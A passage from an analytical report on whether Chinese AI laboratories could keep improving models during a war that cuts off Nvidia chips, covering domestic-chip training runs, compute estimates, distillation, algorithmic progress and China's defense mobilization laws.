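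There is little evidence that DeepSeek's V4 solved the problem of training on Chinese chips, though it is often cited as proof. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, traced the companies' statements and found no evidence of pre-training on Huawei hardware. DeepSeek announced in April that it had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascends had done some of the training, but nobody specified which stage. Ascends could have done post-training while Nvidia chips did the pre-training, because much of post-training consists of having the model write answers and scoring them, which is close to inference.

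Other developers have gone further. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that a growing number of laboratories were trying to move earlier stages of training to domestic chips. The table lists the main reported runs. It gives both total and active parameters because most recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word).

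| Model | Parameters (active) | Chips | What the developer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Qianfan VL, 2025 | not given | over 5,000 Kunlun P800s | continued pre-training of an existing model |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | not given | about 6,000 Ascends | a large training run at about 30% utilization |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | over 50,000, type not named | the whole model |
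| iFlytek's Spark-X2.6, October 2026 | 293 billion (30 billion) | domestic, number not given | reportedly the whole model |
| China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | the whole model |

The iFlytek entry comes from *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (Zhang, 2026), a state media report that relies on the company's account. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that China Telecom trained the model with MindSpore and without CUDA. China Telecom's technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), confirms the model's size.

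The most important case is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan, a food delivery company, released on June 30. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) called it the largest model so far to complete its training on Chinese-made chips. Meituan says that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and that no failure forced it to return to an earlier saved version. Outsiders cannot check these claims, but Cunningham compared them with the model's size and the chips' likely speed and found them consistent and technically feasible.

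Meituan didn't name its chips, but said each had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950. Cunningham thinks the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, or something similar. If so, many may have contained logic dies from Huawei's TSMC stockpile. LongCat would then be good evidence that Chinese software can run a huge cluster, but not that SMIC can supply the chips for one.

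LongCat is also not a frontier model. On Meituan's own tests, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, slightly above the 58.6 percent reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But independent tests put it closer to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. It is unclear from these scores whether the chips were to blame, because Meituan also has much less experience building models than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

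Those two companies still seemed to be keeping Nvidia chips for their most important runs when Cunningham wrote in the summer. DeepSeek may soon stop doing so. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report, based on several industry sources, that the next model will train on Ascends. If DeepSeek pre-trains V5 on them and the model keeps up with its rivals, that will largely refute premise 5.

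Laboratories could also switch to Chinese chips gradually during a war. The Nvidia chips already in China would keep working with their installed software, and most would probably last through a three-year war. Laboratories could keep using them for the hardest runs while engineers moved other work to Ascend chips.

### How much computing LongCat and Kimi K3 took

A standard rule gives the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training:

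operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model reads a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. For LongCat:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0×10^25 operations

If the model had used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, the total would have been 33 times as large. The rule leaves out some computation, such as attention over long texts, so the figure is rough.

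Cunningham estimated that this took about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. He assumed the 30 percent utilization that Huawei had reported for Pangu Ultra and allowed for time lost to failures. Meituan reported "millions of accelerator-days", which suggests at least 2 million. A 910B can do about 3.8×10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If Meituan used 910Bs for 2 million accelerator-days, only about 16 percent of their theoretical arithmetic capacity went into the final model. The training succeeded on Chinese chips, but perhaps less efficiently than Cunningham assumed.

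Moonshot has not said how much text it trained Kimi K3, the base model of K3.1 Pro, on, so Cunningham assumed the same 35 trillion tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, the rule gives 2.2×10^25 operations, and his own estimate is about 2.4×10^25. If Moonshot used twice as much text, both estimates would double.

He then asked how long 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need for a run of that size, and got 49 days. The answer follows from a few assumptions:

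- In 16-bit arithmetic, a 950DT should do about 0.5×10^15 operations a second, half its 8-bit speed.
- 50,000 chips at 30 percent utilization, making progress 75 percent of the time, do 5.6×10^18 useful operations a second.
- 2.4×10^25 ÷ 5.6×10^18 ≈ 4.3 million seconds, or 49 days.

Cunningham's estimates of the run's length range from 33 to 146 days, depending on utilization and lost time. DeepSeek trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which the 950 supports and which could shorten the run considerably. But the published utilization figures of around 30 percent come from clusters of roughly 1,000 to 6,000 chips. A cluster of 50,000 has more parts that can fail and more traffic between chips, so the middle estimate may be too optimistic for a first attempt.

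The final training run may use only a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a new model, including experiments and post-training. A program that needed five times the computing of the final run would occupy the same 50,000 chips for about 245 days. Cunningham concluded that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for much of a year, could support a mostly domestic program on the scale of K3. Even 50,000 chips is about a fifth of the 950DTs that Huawei might make in 2026 with Chinese memory. China could therefore run a few such programs, but hardly one for every laboratory that now builds large models.

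Chinese developers complain that they have too little computing power. In December, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed the shortage, Chi and Xu reported.

### How many Huawei chips replace one Nvidia chip

In July Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, and that these were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's. The remark comes from a leaked transcript. Cunningham compared Huawei's newest chips with Nvidia's GB300 and found that four to one was reasonable for inference but much too favorable to Huawei for training:

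| What the chips are doing | Ascends needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Holding and moving data in memory | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic | about 5 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 |
| Frontier training | 8 to 10 |

Inference depends heavily on memory speed, where Huawei is only a factor of two behind Nvidia. It runs on fairly small groups of chips, so a fault in one group doesn't stop the others. Training depends far more on arithmetic speed, where Huawei is a factor of five behind, and tens of thousands of chips have to stay synchronized. Software inefficiency and failures multiply the gap. Suppose an Nvidia cluster had 40 percent utilization and made progress 90 percent of the time, while a Huawei cluster managed 30 percent and 65 percent. The fivefold gap in arithmetic speed would become a ninefold gap in training speed.

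Results from DeepSeek's live service support the lower ratio for inference. CFi.CN's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) reported that an Ascend 950DT running V4.1 Flash earned 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, against 318.1 yuan for a chip on an unnamed comparison platform. If the price per token is the same, the comparison chip did 2.7 times as much work, although CFi.CN presents the figures as a cost advantage for Huawei. The service is fast. TechNode described a two-hour sample in which half of the users' requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, although the system had already stored most of the input from earlier requests.

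Cunningham thinks 16,000 Ascends could handle DeepSeek's current demand and much of its post-training. The same chips would need about five months for the final training run of a model the size of K3, if they did nothing else. A government with both Ascends and Nvidia chips would therefore get the most out of them by running models on the Ascends and saving the Nvidia chips for training. ByteDance and Tencent had already planned to divide the work this way by 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman.

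### Ideas from abroad

War could also interrupt Chinese laboratories' access to foreign ideas. They learn from foreign papers and open-weight models, and American companies accuse them of large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Losing foreign papers would probably do limited harm. The leading American companies publish little about how their best models work, so there is less to lose than a few years ago. Chinese researchers also produce much of the open literature. In 2022 they made up as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Chan. DeepSeek invented GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, and an OpenAI research leader quoted by Hugging Face credited it with speeding up the work of most American laboratories. Foreign researchers would still post papers online unless their governments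 stopped them. Chinese researchers would miss conferences, visits and informal conversation, and nobody has tried to measure that loss.

Distillation is more controversial. At an April 16 House hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan said that Anthropic had attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google had documented similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was using them. The three companies now share information to stop this. But Chan also said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

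In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, an earlier model, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but said that web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models. This addresses the accusation about R1 but not the later ones about Claude.

If each of the 16 million distillation exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they came to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of LongCat's pre-training text. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but in post-training a small number of good examples can make a large difference. The Shenzhen team used only 10,000 worked examples in the last stage of training V4 Flash to solve planning problems such as scheduling and transport. Together with further pre-training on specialist texts, these examples raised its average score from 60.5 to 71.8 percent, above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini.

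That team also found a partial substitute for a stronger teacher model by having its model generate its own examples and using mathematical software to check training material. The same approach works for programming and mathematics, where a computer can test an answer. It works less well for writing, judgment and long office tasks, where the outputs of a better model are more useful, so Chinese models would probably suffer most in those skills.

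American laboratories would have trouble cutting off access completely. Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse customers in China, and the campaigns happened anyway. In a war they could demand proof of identity and watch more closely for suspicious patterns, but someone in a third country could still collect answers and send them on, since the 32 billion tokens above would fit on a memory stick. Chinese companies would also find it harder to use American coding assistants. TechNode reported in November that ByteDance was tightening its employees' access to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex, even when they paid for it themselves, so some of its engineers evidently relied on them. Those engineers would have to use Chinese models instead.

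No published study has separated distillation from the other sources of Chinese progress. Suppose it accounts for a quarter of a Chinese laboratory's yearly progress. Losing it entirely would put the laboratory another three months behind after one year of war and six months behind after two, even if it had all the chips it wanted. Its models would still improve, because the other three-quarters would come from its own research and computing.

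## Whether models can improve when the number of chips barely grows

Chinese laboratories could probably train new models during a long war, but their computing power would barely grow from year to year. The argument's sixth premise is that models stop improving when laboratories cannot add chips. Past progress gives this premise some support. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to larger training runs. Over the period it covers, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers made training only 7.5 times as efficient. But it also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a laboratory's own methods matter a great deal.

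### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a laboratory can match last year's model with half the compute, its methods have become twice as efficient. Researchers combine this gain with the hardware in a single measure:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.8-fold each year. But growth in physical compute contributed more to progress over those years than better algorithms did.

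Later estimates vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. That figure includes post-training, which the older study left out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, but it measures how much less compute developers need to reach a level of capability that somebody has already reached. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held training data and model size fixed and found a gain of only 1.6-fold a year.

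One likely reason for the spread is that much of the progress comes from better training data, as Epoch AI argues. That would help a country short of chips, because people can do part of the work of improving data. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang told investors that half of his core researchers were labeling data, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast this work could expand. The transcript is a translation of a leaked record that Liang has not confirmed.

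### Two years with a fixed stock

Suppose a laboratory's physical compute stays the same for two years, while the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months. After three halvings, the laboratory's effective compute would be eight times as large. A rival that used the same methods and tripled its physical compute each year would have nine times the hardware and the same eightfold gain, so its effective compute would grow 72-fold.

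The first laboratory has a much better model than before, but the rival's advantage in effective compute has grown ninefold. Faster algorithmic progress would not change that ninefold increase. At Ho's newer rate of tenfold a year, the two laboratories would gain 100-fold and 900-fold. The rival's advantage would stay the same only if the war stopped its chip supply too.

The example assumes that new methods reach both laboratories and help both equally. The table relaxes these assumptions for the laboratory with the fixed stock, while the rival still gains 72-fold:

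| Assumption | Growth in effective compute over two years | Growth in the rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All new methods arrive and work equally well | 8-fold | 9-fold |
| A third of progress came from abroad and stops | 4-fold | 18-fold |
| Half of progress requires growing compute | 2.8-fold | 25-fold |
| Both of these losses | 2-fold | 36-fold |
| 88 percent of progress requires growing compute | 1.3-fold | 56-fold |

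The shares refer to the number of halvings. Losing a third of progress, for example, leaves two halvings instead of three.

The 88 percent comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older type that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Most other improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and the gain didn't grow with scale.

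Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of text the model reads. They warn that limits on computing, including on chip supply, could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially.

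The last row of the table still understates what China could gain. A laboratory that had kept its 2017 budget forever would have gained roughly 77-fold by switching to transformers, because a new method helps immediately at whatever scale a laboratory already works. It would have missed only the additional gain from growing. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments also used fewer than 10^18 operations, but their conclusions are extrapolated to budgets about 100,000 times as large.

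Training runs could also grow for a while even if the stock of chips did not. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s could finish a run ten times the size of Kimi K3's in about 46 days. If the final run takes a fifth of a program's computing, the whole program would occupy those chips for about 230 days. Runs that triple in size each year grow about tenfold in two years, so one or two Chinese laboratories might match the rival's growth for that long if other users gave up their chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that China can pool enough chips to match the largest American runs for now, but will no longer be able to when a single model needs millions of chips.

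### How much slower progress would be

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) breaks the growth of effective compute into three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger spending on it and 3 for better algorithms. Together they give about 11-fold growth a year. Without the two hardware factors, 3-fold growth remains. If a model's ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is roughly how researchers draw the trend, a laboratory with fixed hardware would progress at 45 percent of its former speed:

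ln 3 ÷ ln 11.25 = 0.45

A different measure gives almost the same answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long skilled people need for the tasks that models can finish. That time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of this growth, with a range of 31 to 71 percent. If only algorithms improved, the time would double about every 285 days, with a range of 185 to 420 days.

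Both calculations use data from a period when laboratories gained chips for experiments every year, so a laboratory under blockade would probably do somewhat worse. But even a third of the earlier rate of progress would produce clearly better models after a year or two. Premise 6 is therefore very probably wrong in its strict form. The weaker claim, that more computing makes progress faster, is well supported and implies that China would still fall further behind.

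### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

A more optimistic view is that a chip shortage would push Chinese laboratories to find better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that risky ideas are easier to try in small training runs because less is lost if they fail than in an enormous run. In the leaked transcript, Liang similarly said of American companies and low costs that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that Chinese laboratories can innovate close to the frontier despite their lack of computing power because models are often published in China.

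Moonshot's Kimi K3 is good evidence for this view. The model uses only 16 of its 896 expert networks for each token, so it needs about a twenty-seventh of the arithmetic it would need if it used all its parameters. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took about a quarter of 10^26 operations, a level that the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Yet Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that K3 rivaled leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks when it came out.

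DeepSeek has done something similar twice. Its R1 model of 2025 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. In July 2026 it released a new version of V4 Flash with the same design and size as the April preview. DeepSeek says extra post-training alone made it better than the preview of the much larger V4 Pro on several coding and agent tests. In a war, a laboratory would have to improve its models in much the same way.

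But these successes took place in peacetime. DeepSeek and Moonshot had Nvidia chips for their most important runs, and they could learn from foreign results, including the outputs of American models. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked before DeepSeek built R1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. Google and OpenAI also developed transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models, which were much larger advances than most made by compute-poor laboratories.

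A war would not stop all of this learning. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, academics who knew only the outline of its design built a somewhat weaker version within seven months. Chinese laboratories could still see what new American products did, and knowing what is possible would help them decide where to spend their limited chips. They would lose many of the details, so the table's assumption that a third of progress stops may be reasonable, but nobody has measured the share.

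American companies can also copy the efficient designs of models that Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes, and run them on more chips. A method that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in computing power. Epoch AI concludes that Chinese laboratories probably can't make up for such a gap even by combining new ideas, copying and distillation. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

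Experiments are a large part of that spending. Both MiniMax and Zhipu used more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, even though they could copy some of what others had learned. Liang said the earliest stage of research "needs very few" chips. But Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory without spare chips would have to risk using methods it had not tested at large scale or give up a production run to test them.

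Chinese founders still describe computing as a constraint, despite gains in efficiency. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026), Liang named it as the one thing that keeps Chinese laboratories from catching up. Bloomberg has not verified the transcript, but *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang's frustration over the published remarks helped delay a funding round, which suggests that at least some of the remarks are genuine. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Founders who want more chips and money have a reason to stress the shortage, but the spending figures support their account.

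### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could replace some of the help that Chinese researchers now get from abroad. They can write code, run experiments and try to reconstruct a foreign method from a brief description. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Liang said DeepSeek wants each new model above all to help its staff build the next one.

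Chinese laboratories still rely partly on American programming tools. Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance researcher, said in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was ubiquitous in his laboratory. In a war, Chinese models would replace it, and they would be good enough for much of the work.

The harder problem is that AI systems doing research run on the same chips as everything else. Suppose a laboratory moves a fifth of its experiment chips to running these systems. It can then do only 80 percent as many experiments, so it has to learn 25 percent more from each one to make the same progress. At first, the systems could easily achieve that by choosing better experiments. The benefit would shrink as they produced more good ideas than the remaining chips could test.

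How soon that happens depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labor can replace computing. Labor replaces computing easily in the paper's basic model, but hardly at all when the model allows for experiments growing along with the largest models. In that second case, extra researchers without extra chips add almost nothing. More than a year later, Chan and colleagues still call the evidence mixed. The pessimistic result may apply less to a blockaded laboratory, because its largest models would grow slowly and its experiments would not have to grow much either.

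Tadepalli's model comes closer to wartime conditions because it holds both chips and human researchers fixed. It estimates whether AI research would speed itself up. Progress slows unless each doubling of total past research effort at least doubles the work that AI researchers get out of a chip. The central estimate is a 2.1-fold gain, just above that threshold, and progress accelerated in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. In most of the others, AI models kept improving, but more and more slowly. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it probably overstates what China could achieve with a fixed stock.

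Phil Trammell argues in a July report, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could also limit how much AI researchers achieve, even if there are millions of them. If so, the American advantage in chips would matter less, because additional AI researchers would add little. Otherwise, the advantage would matter more as AI took over research, because American laboratories could run more and better AI researchers and still have more chips left to test their ideas.

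## How the Chinese state could mobilize its AI companies

A laboratory that can't buy chips might still get them if the government takes them from someone else. The argument's seventh premise is that state direction and money could not make up for the resources lost in a war. State direction works only if Beijing is both able and willing to move chips, electricity and engineers to its best laboratories.

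### What the laws allow

The most important law is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. The original version already allowed a mobilization committee to issue directives to businesses, according to a Library of Congress summary (2010). Lawmakers revised the law for the first time in August 2026, and the new version took effect on October 1, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

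党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) gives the text of China's National Defense Mobilization Law, which takes effect on October 1, 2026. Under Article 13, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on mobilization, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires immediate action, Article 14 lets the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, act at once and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. The grounds for mobilization include threats to China's "development interests". The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) suggests that Beijing could therefore use the law short of war. A chip embargo might well qualify as such a threat, so mobilization could begin before any fighting.

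The table lists the main powers. Article numbers for the mobilization law are from the April draft. The numbers in the final version are one or two higher, and the wording may differ in places.

| Instrument | Data centers and chips | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilization law, revised 2026 | governments can requisition facilities and equipment, with compensation (61–65), and control telecoms, information networks and energy (71) | adults must perform defense service, and age limits do not apply to specialists (56); companies may have to adopt special working rules (71) |
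| National Defense Law, revised 2020 | in a state of war, the state pools material and financial resources (52) | the state pools people too (52) |
| National Intelligence Law, 2017 | intelligence officers can requisition premises and communications equipment (17) | citizens and organizations must assist intelligence work (7, 14) |
| Party committees and state shareholdings | influence over company decisions | influence over appointments |
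| Military-civil fusion | listed projects must meet military requirements (27–28 of the mobilization law) | companies train support teams for the armed forces |

Under requisition, the government uses property temporarily and has to return it. The final law also provides for expropriation, which is permanent. The chapter's title in the final text includes both, although the Institute for the Study of War describes expropriation as a replacement for requisition.

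Data centers and accelerators fall within the draft's definition of civilian resources, which covers equipment and premises that organizations use for production or services. But the procedure is for military needs. The armed forces, the armed police or the militia submit a request, and a local government carries it out. There is no obvious way to use it to transfer Tencent's chips to DeepSeek for a civilian product such as a chatbot.

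DeepSeek would have a stronger claim as a military supplier. Article 47 of the draft requires companies that provide energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production to serve that work first. A laboratory building a model for military intelligence could therefore ask for priority if officials accepted the model as a military product.

Article 8 of the law mentions only "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields", although Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) describes it as bringing AI explicitly into the mobilization system. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* argues more carefully that the system treats models such as Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilize. The army can download a model with published weights without using the law, but it would need the law to get chips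 to run the model and engineers to adapt it.

The defense and intelligence laws add less. The 2020 defense law gave the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for defense work that it had shared with the State Council, according to JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021). The law also requires fair compensation for owners' direct losses, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). The intelligence law would help the state obtain data or access to a company's systems, but it is poorly suited to running an industry.

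Party committees have substantial authority in state-owned companies such as China Telecom, but much less in private ones. The state also holds small stakes in some private companies. In 2021, for example, a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Such a stake gives officials information and a say in board decisions, but not the power to requisition a data center.

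Military-civil fusion is a policy that makes civilian technology, companies and staff available to the armed forces, and military technology available to companies. Datenna notes that the revised mobilization law turns several of the policy's principles into statute. For instance, if officials put data centers on the list of projects with military uses, builders would have to meet military requirements from the design stage.

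### What Beijing already does in peacetime

Officials already direct much of the industry without declaring an emergency. The clearest case is their control over purchases of Nvidia's H200, which Chinese companies wanted and Washington had approved for sale. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had also told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review, which opened the way for their use in sensitive sectors.

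The state also influences who gets domestic chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials were intervening in how SMIC divided its output and were giving Huawei priority. It is less clear who decides which laboratories get Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly has an allocation of about 16,000, but this may not be the state's doing, since Huawei has its own commercial reasons to favor such a prominent customer.

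Beijing has also restricted travel by AI staff. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In a war, formal exit bans would be a small further step.

China's armed forces already buy from the AI industry. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that procurement records of the military and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Such records can refer to a contractor that installs DeepSeek's free model, so they don't show that DeepSeek itself works for the military.

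Beijing put Chinese chipmakers ahead of Chinese laboratories when it kept out H200s, which would have given the laboratories more computing power. An embargo would remove the conflict between their interests, because there would be no foreign chips to refuse.

### The national computing plan

The largest peacetime project is a national network of data centers, often described as a $295 billion plan. That figure comes from Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (June 9, 2026). Its unnamed sources described spending 2 trillion yuan over five years, with domestic suppliers providing at least 80 percent of technology such as AI chips. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centers and link them by 2028. The plan was still in early discussions, and the total excluded spending by private companies such as Alibaba.

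Bloomberg described the investment goal as previously unreported, but Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the 2 trillion yuan to a January 2025 press conference. Officials there announced guidelines for national data infrastructure and predicted investment of that size over five years. The earlier figure was a forecast of total investment, so it may not cover exactly the same spending. Trivium China also points out that 2 trillion yuan is small by American standards. It comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies expect to invest $760 billion in 2026.

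Even so, the plan has more money than Huawei has chips to sell. At recent prices, all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would cost about 140 billion yuan:

- 750,000 of the 950PR at 80,000 yuan each cost 60 billion yuan.
- 320,000 of the 950DT at 250,000 yuan each cost 80 billion yuan.

The plan would spend 400 billion yuan a year, though much of that would go on buildings, cables and other equipment.

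Part of the network already exists. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.2 million H100s, somewhat more than ChinaTalk's estimate. More than 70 dedicated links connect the main computing hubs with other regions. A national platform sells computing from more than 200 providers and has over 10,000 business customers.

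That platform suits a company that wants to rent some chips for an afternoon, but it would do little for a frontier training run.

### What pooling would gain

Suppose ten laboratories each have 20,000 H100e for training. If the government gave all of them to one laboratory, that laboratory would have 200,000 without any new chips. At the eight-month halving time used earlier, better algorithms would take about 27 months to provide the same tenfold gain. But the country's total computing would not change, so it could train either one model with ten times the computing or ten models with the original amount each. The country could make this gain only once.

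Officials would first have to find the chips, and owners of smuggled accelerators have good reasons not to disclose them. The revised mobilization law may help officials find them. Experts interviewed by China Military Online in October said companies now have a legal duty to supply data for surveys of mobilization resources. After mobilization, officials can also collect information directly when normal channels fail. The draft of the law allows fines for companies that refuse or submit false figures.

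Moving the chips would be easy compared with making them work together. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes in total, or roughly 80 truckloads by weight. The servers would need about 130 MW of power before cooling, a little under half the load that the cooling at Horinger can support. Engineers would then have to build a new high-speed network to connect them, and Huawei's supply of switches depends partly on chips from TSMC.

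xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days. It had an existing factory building, new servers of a single type and the manufacturers' help. A Chinese team with used servers and no help from Nvidia would probably take longer. If the chips were idle for even four months, they would lose a third of a year's work. Relocation would make sense in a three-year war but would be a poor choice in one that Beijing expected to end by the autumn.

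Linking distant sites would avoid the move. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes China Computing Net, which is led by the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei and combines data centers with different kinds of chips. But the lines between cities are slow for training. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending one copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes more than four minutes. The sites would have to train separately and exchange results every few hours. CSIS reports that China is already training models across several data centers, but that doing so at the frontier would require breakthroughs in asynchronous training, in which each site continues without waiting for the others.

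Post-training is easier to spread across sites because separate groups of chips can generate the practice answers independently. Ascend chips in one city could generate the answers while Nvidia chips in another used them to update the model. A government could therefore pool a good deal of computing power for post-training, even from incompatible chips, without moving any of them.

The easiest way to pool computing power would be to reassign work among existing chips. Officials could move everyday inference onto H20s and Ascend 950PRs, then give one laboratory at a time full use of the largest existing clusters. This would cause little delay, but no training run could be larger than the biggest site or group of linked sites could support.

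Pooling could also deprive China of some of its best ideas. If each of four laboratories had an independent 30 percent chance of finding an important new method in a given year, there would be a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one succeeded. A merged laboratory with all the chips would have to more than double that 30 percent chance to do as well. Chinese laboratories also learn from each other. Chan gives the example of Z.ai, which adopted DeepSeek's method for reading long texts with less computation.

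Some Chinese scientists think the competition wastes computing. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quoted by MERICS, complained in 2024 that a "battle of a hundred models" had scattered resources and delayed a model of national importance. He wanted the state to form teams like those of its old nuclear and satellite programme.

But the state might pick the wrong teams. In July 2023 it chose Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba to lead work on national standards for language models. Only Alibaba is among the three laboratories that now matter most. The other two, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were new that year, and a government pooling chips then would almost certainly have passed them over. If a war started soon, officials would have better information, because they could compare finished models. The risk would grow in a long war, because a new company with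 a good idea would have no chips to test it on.

### Whether frontier AI would come first

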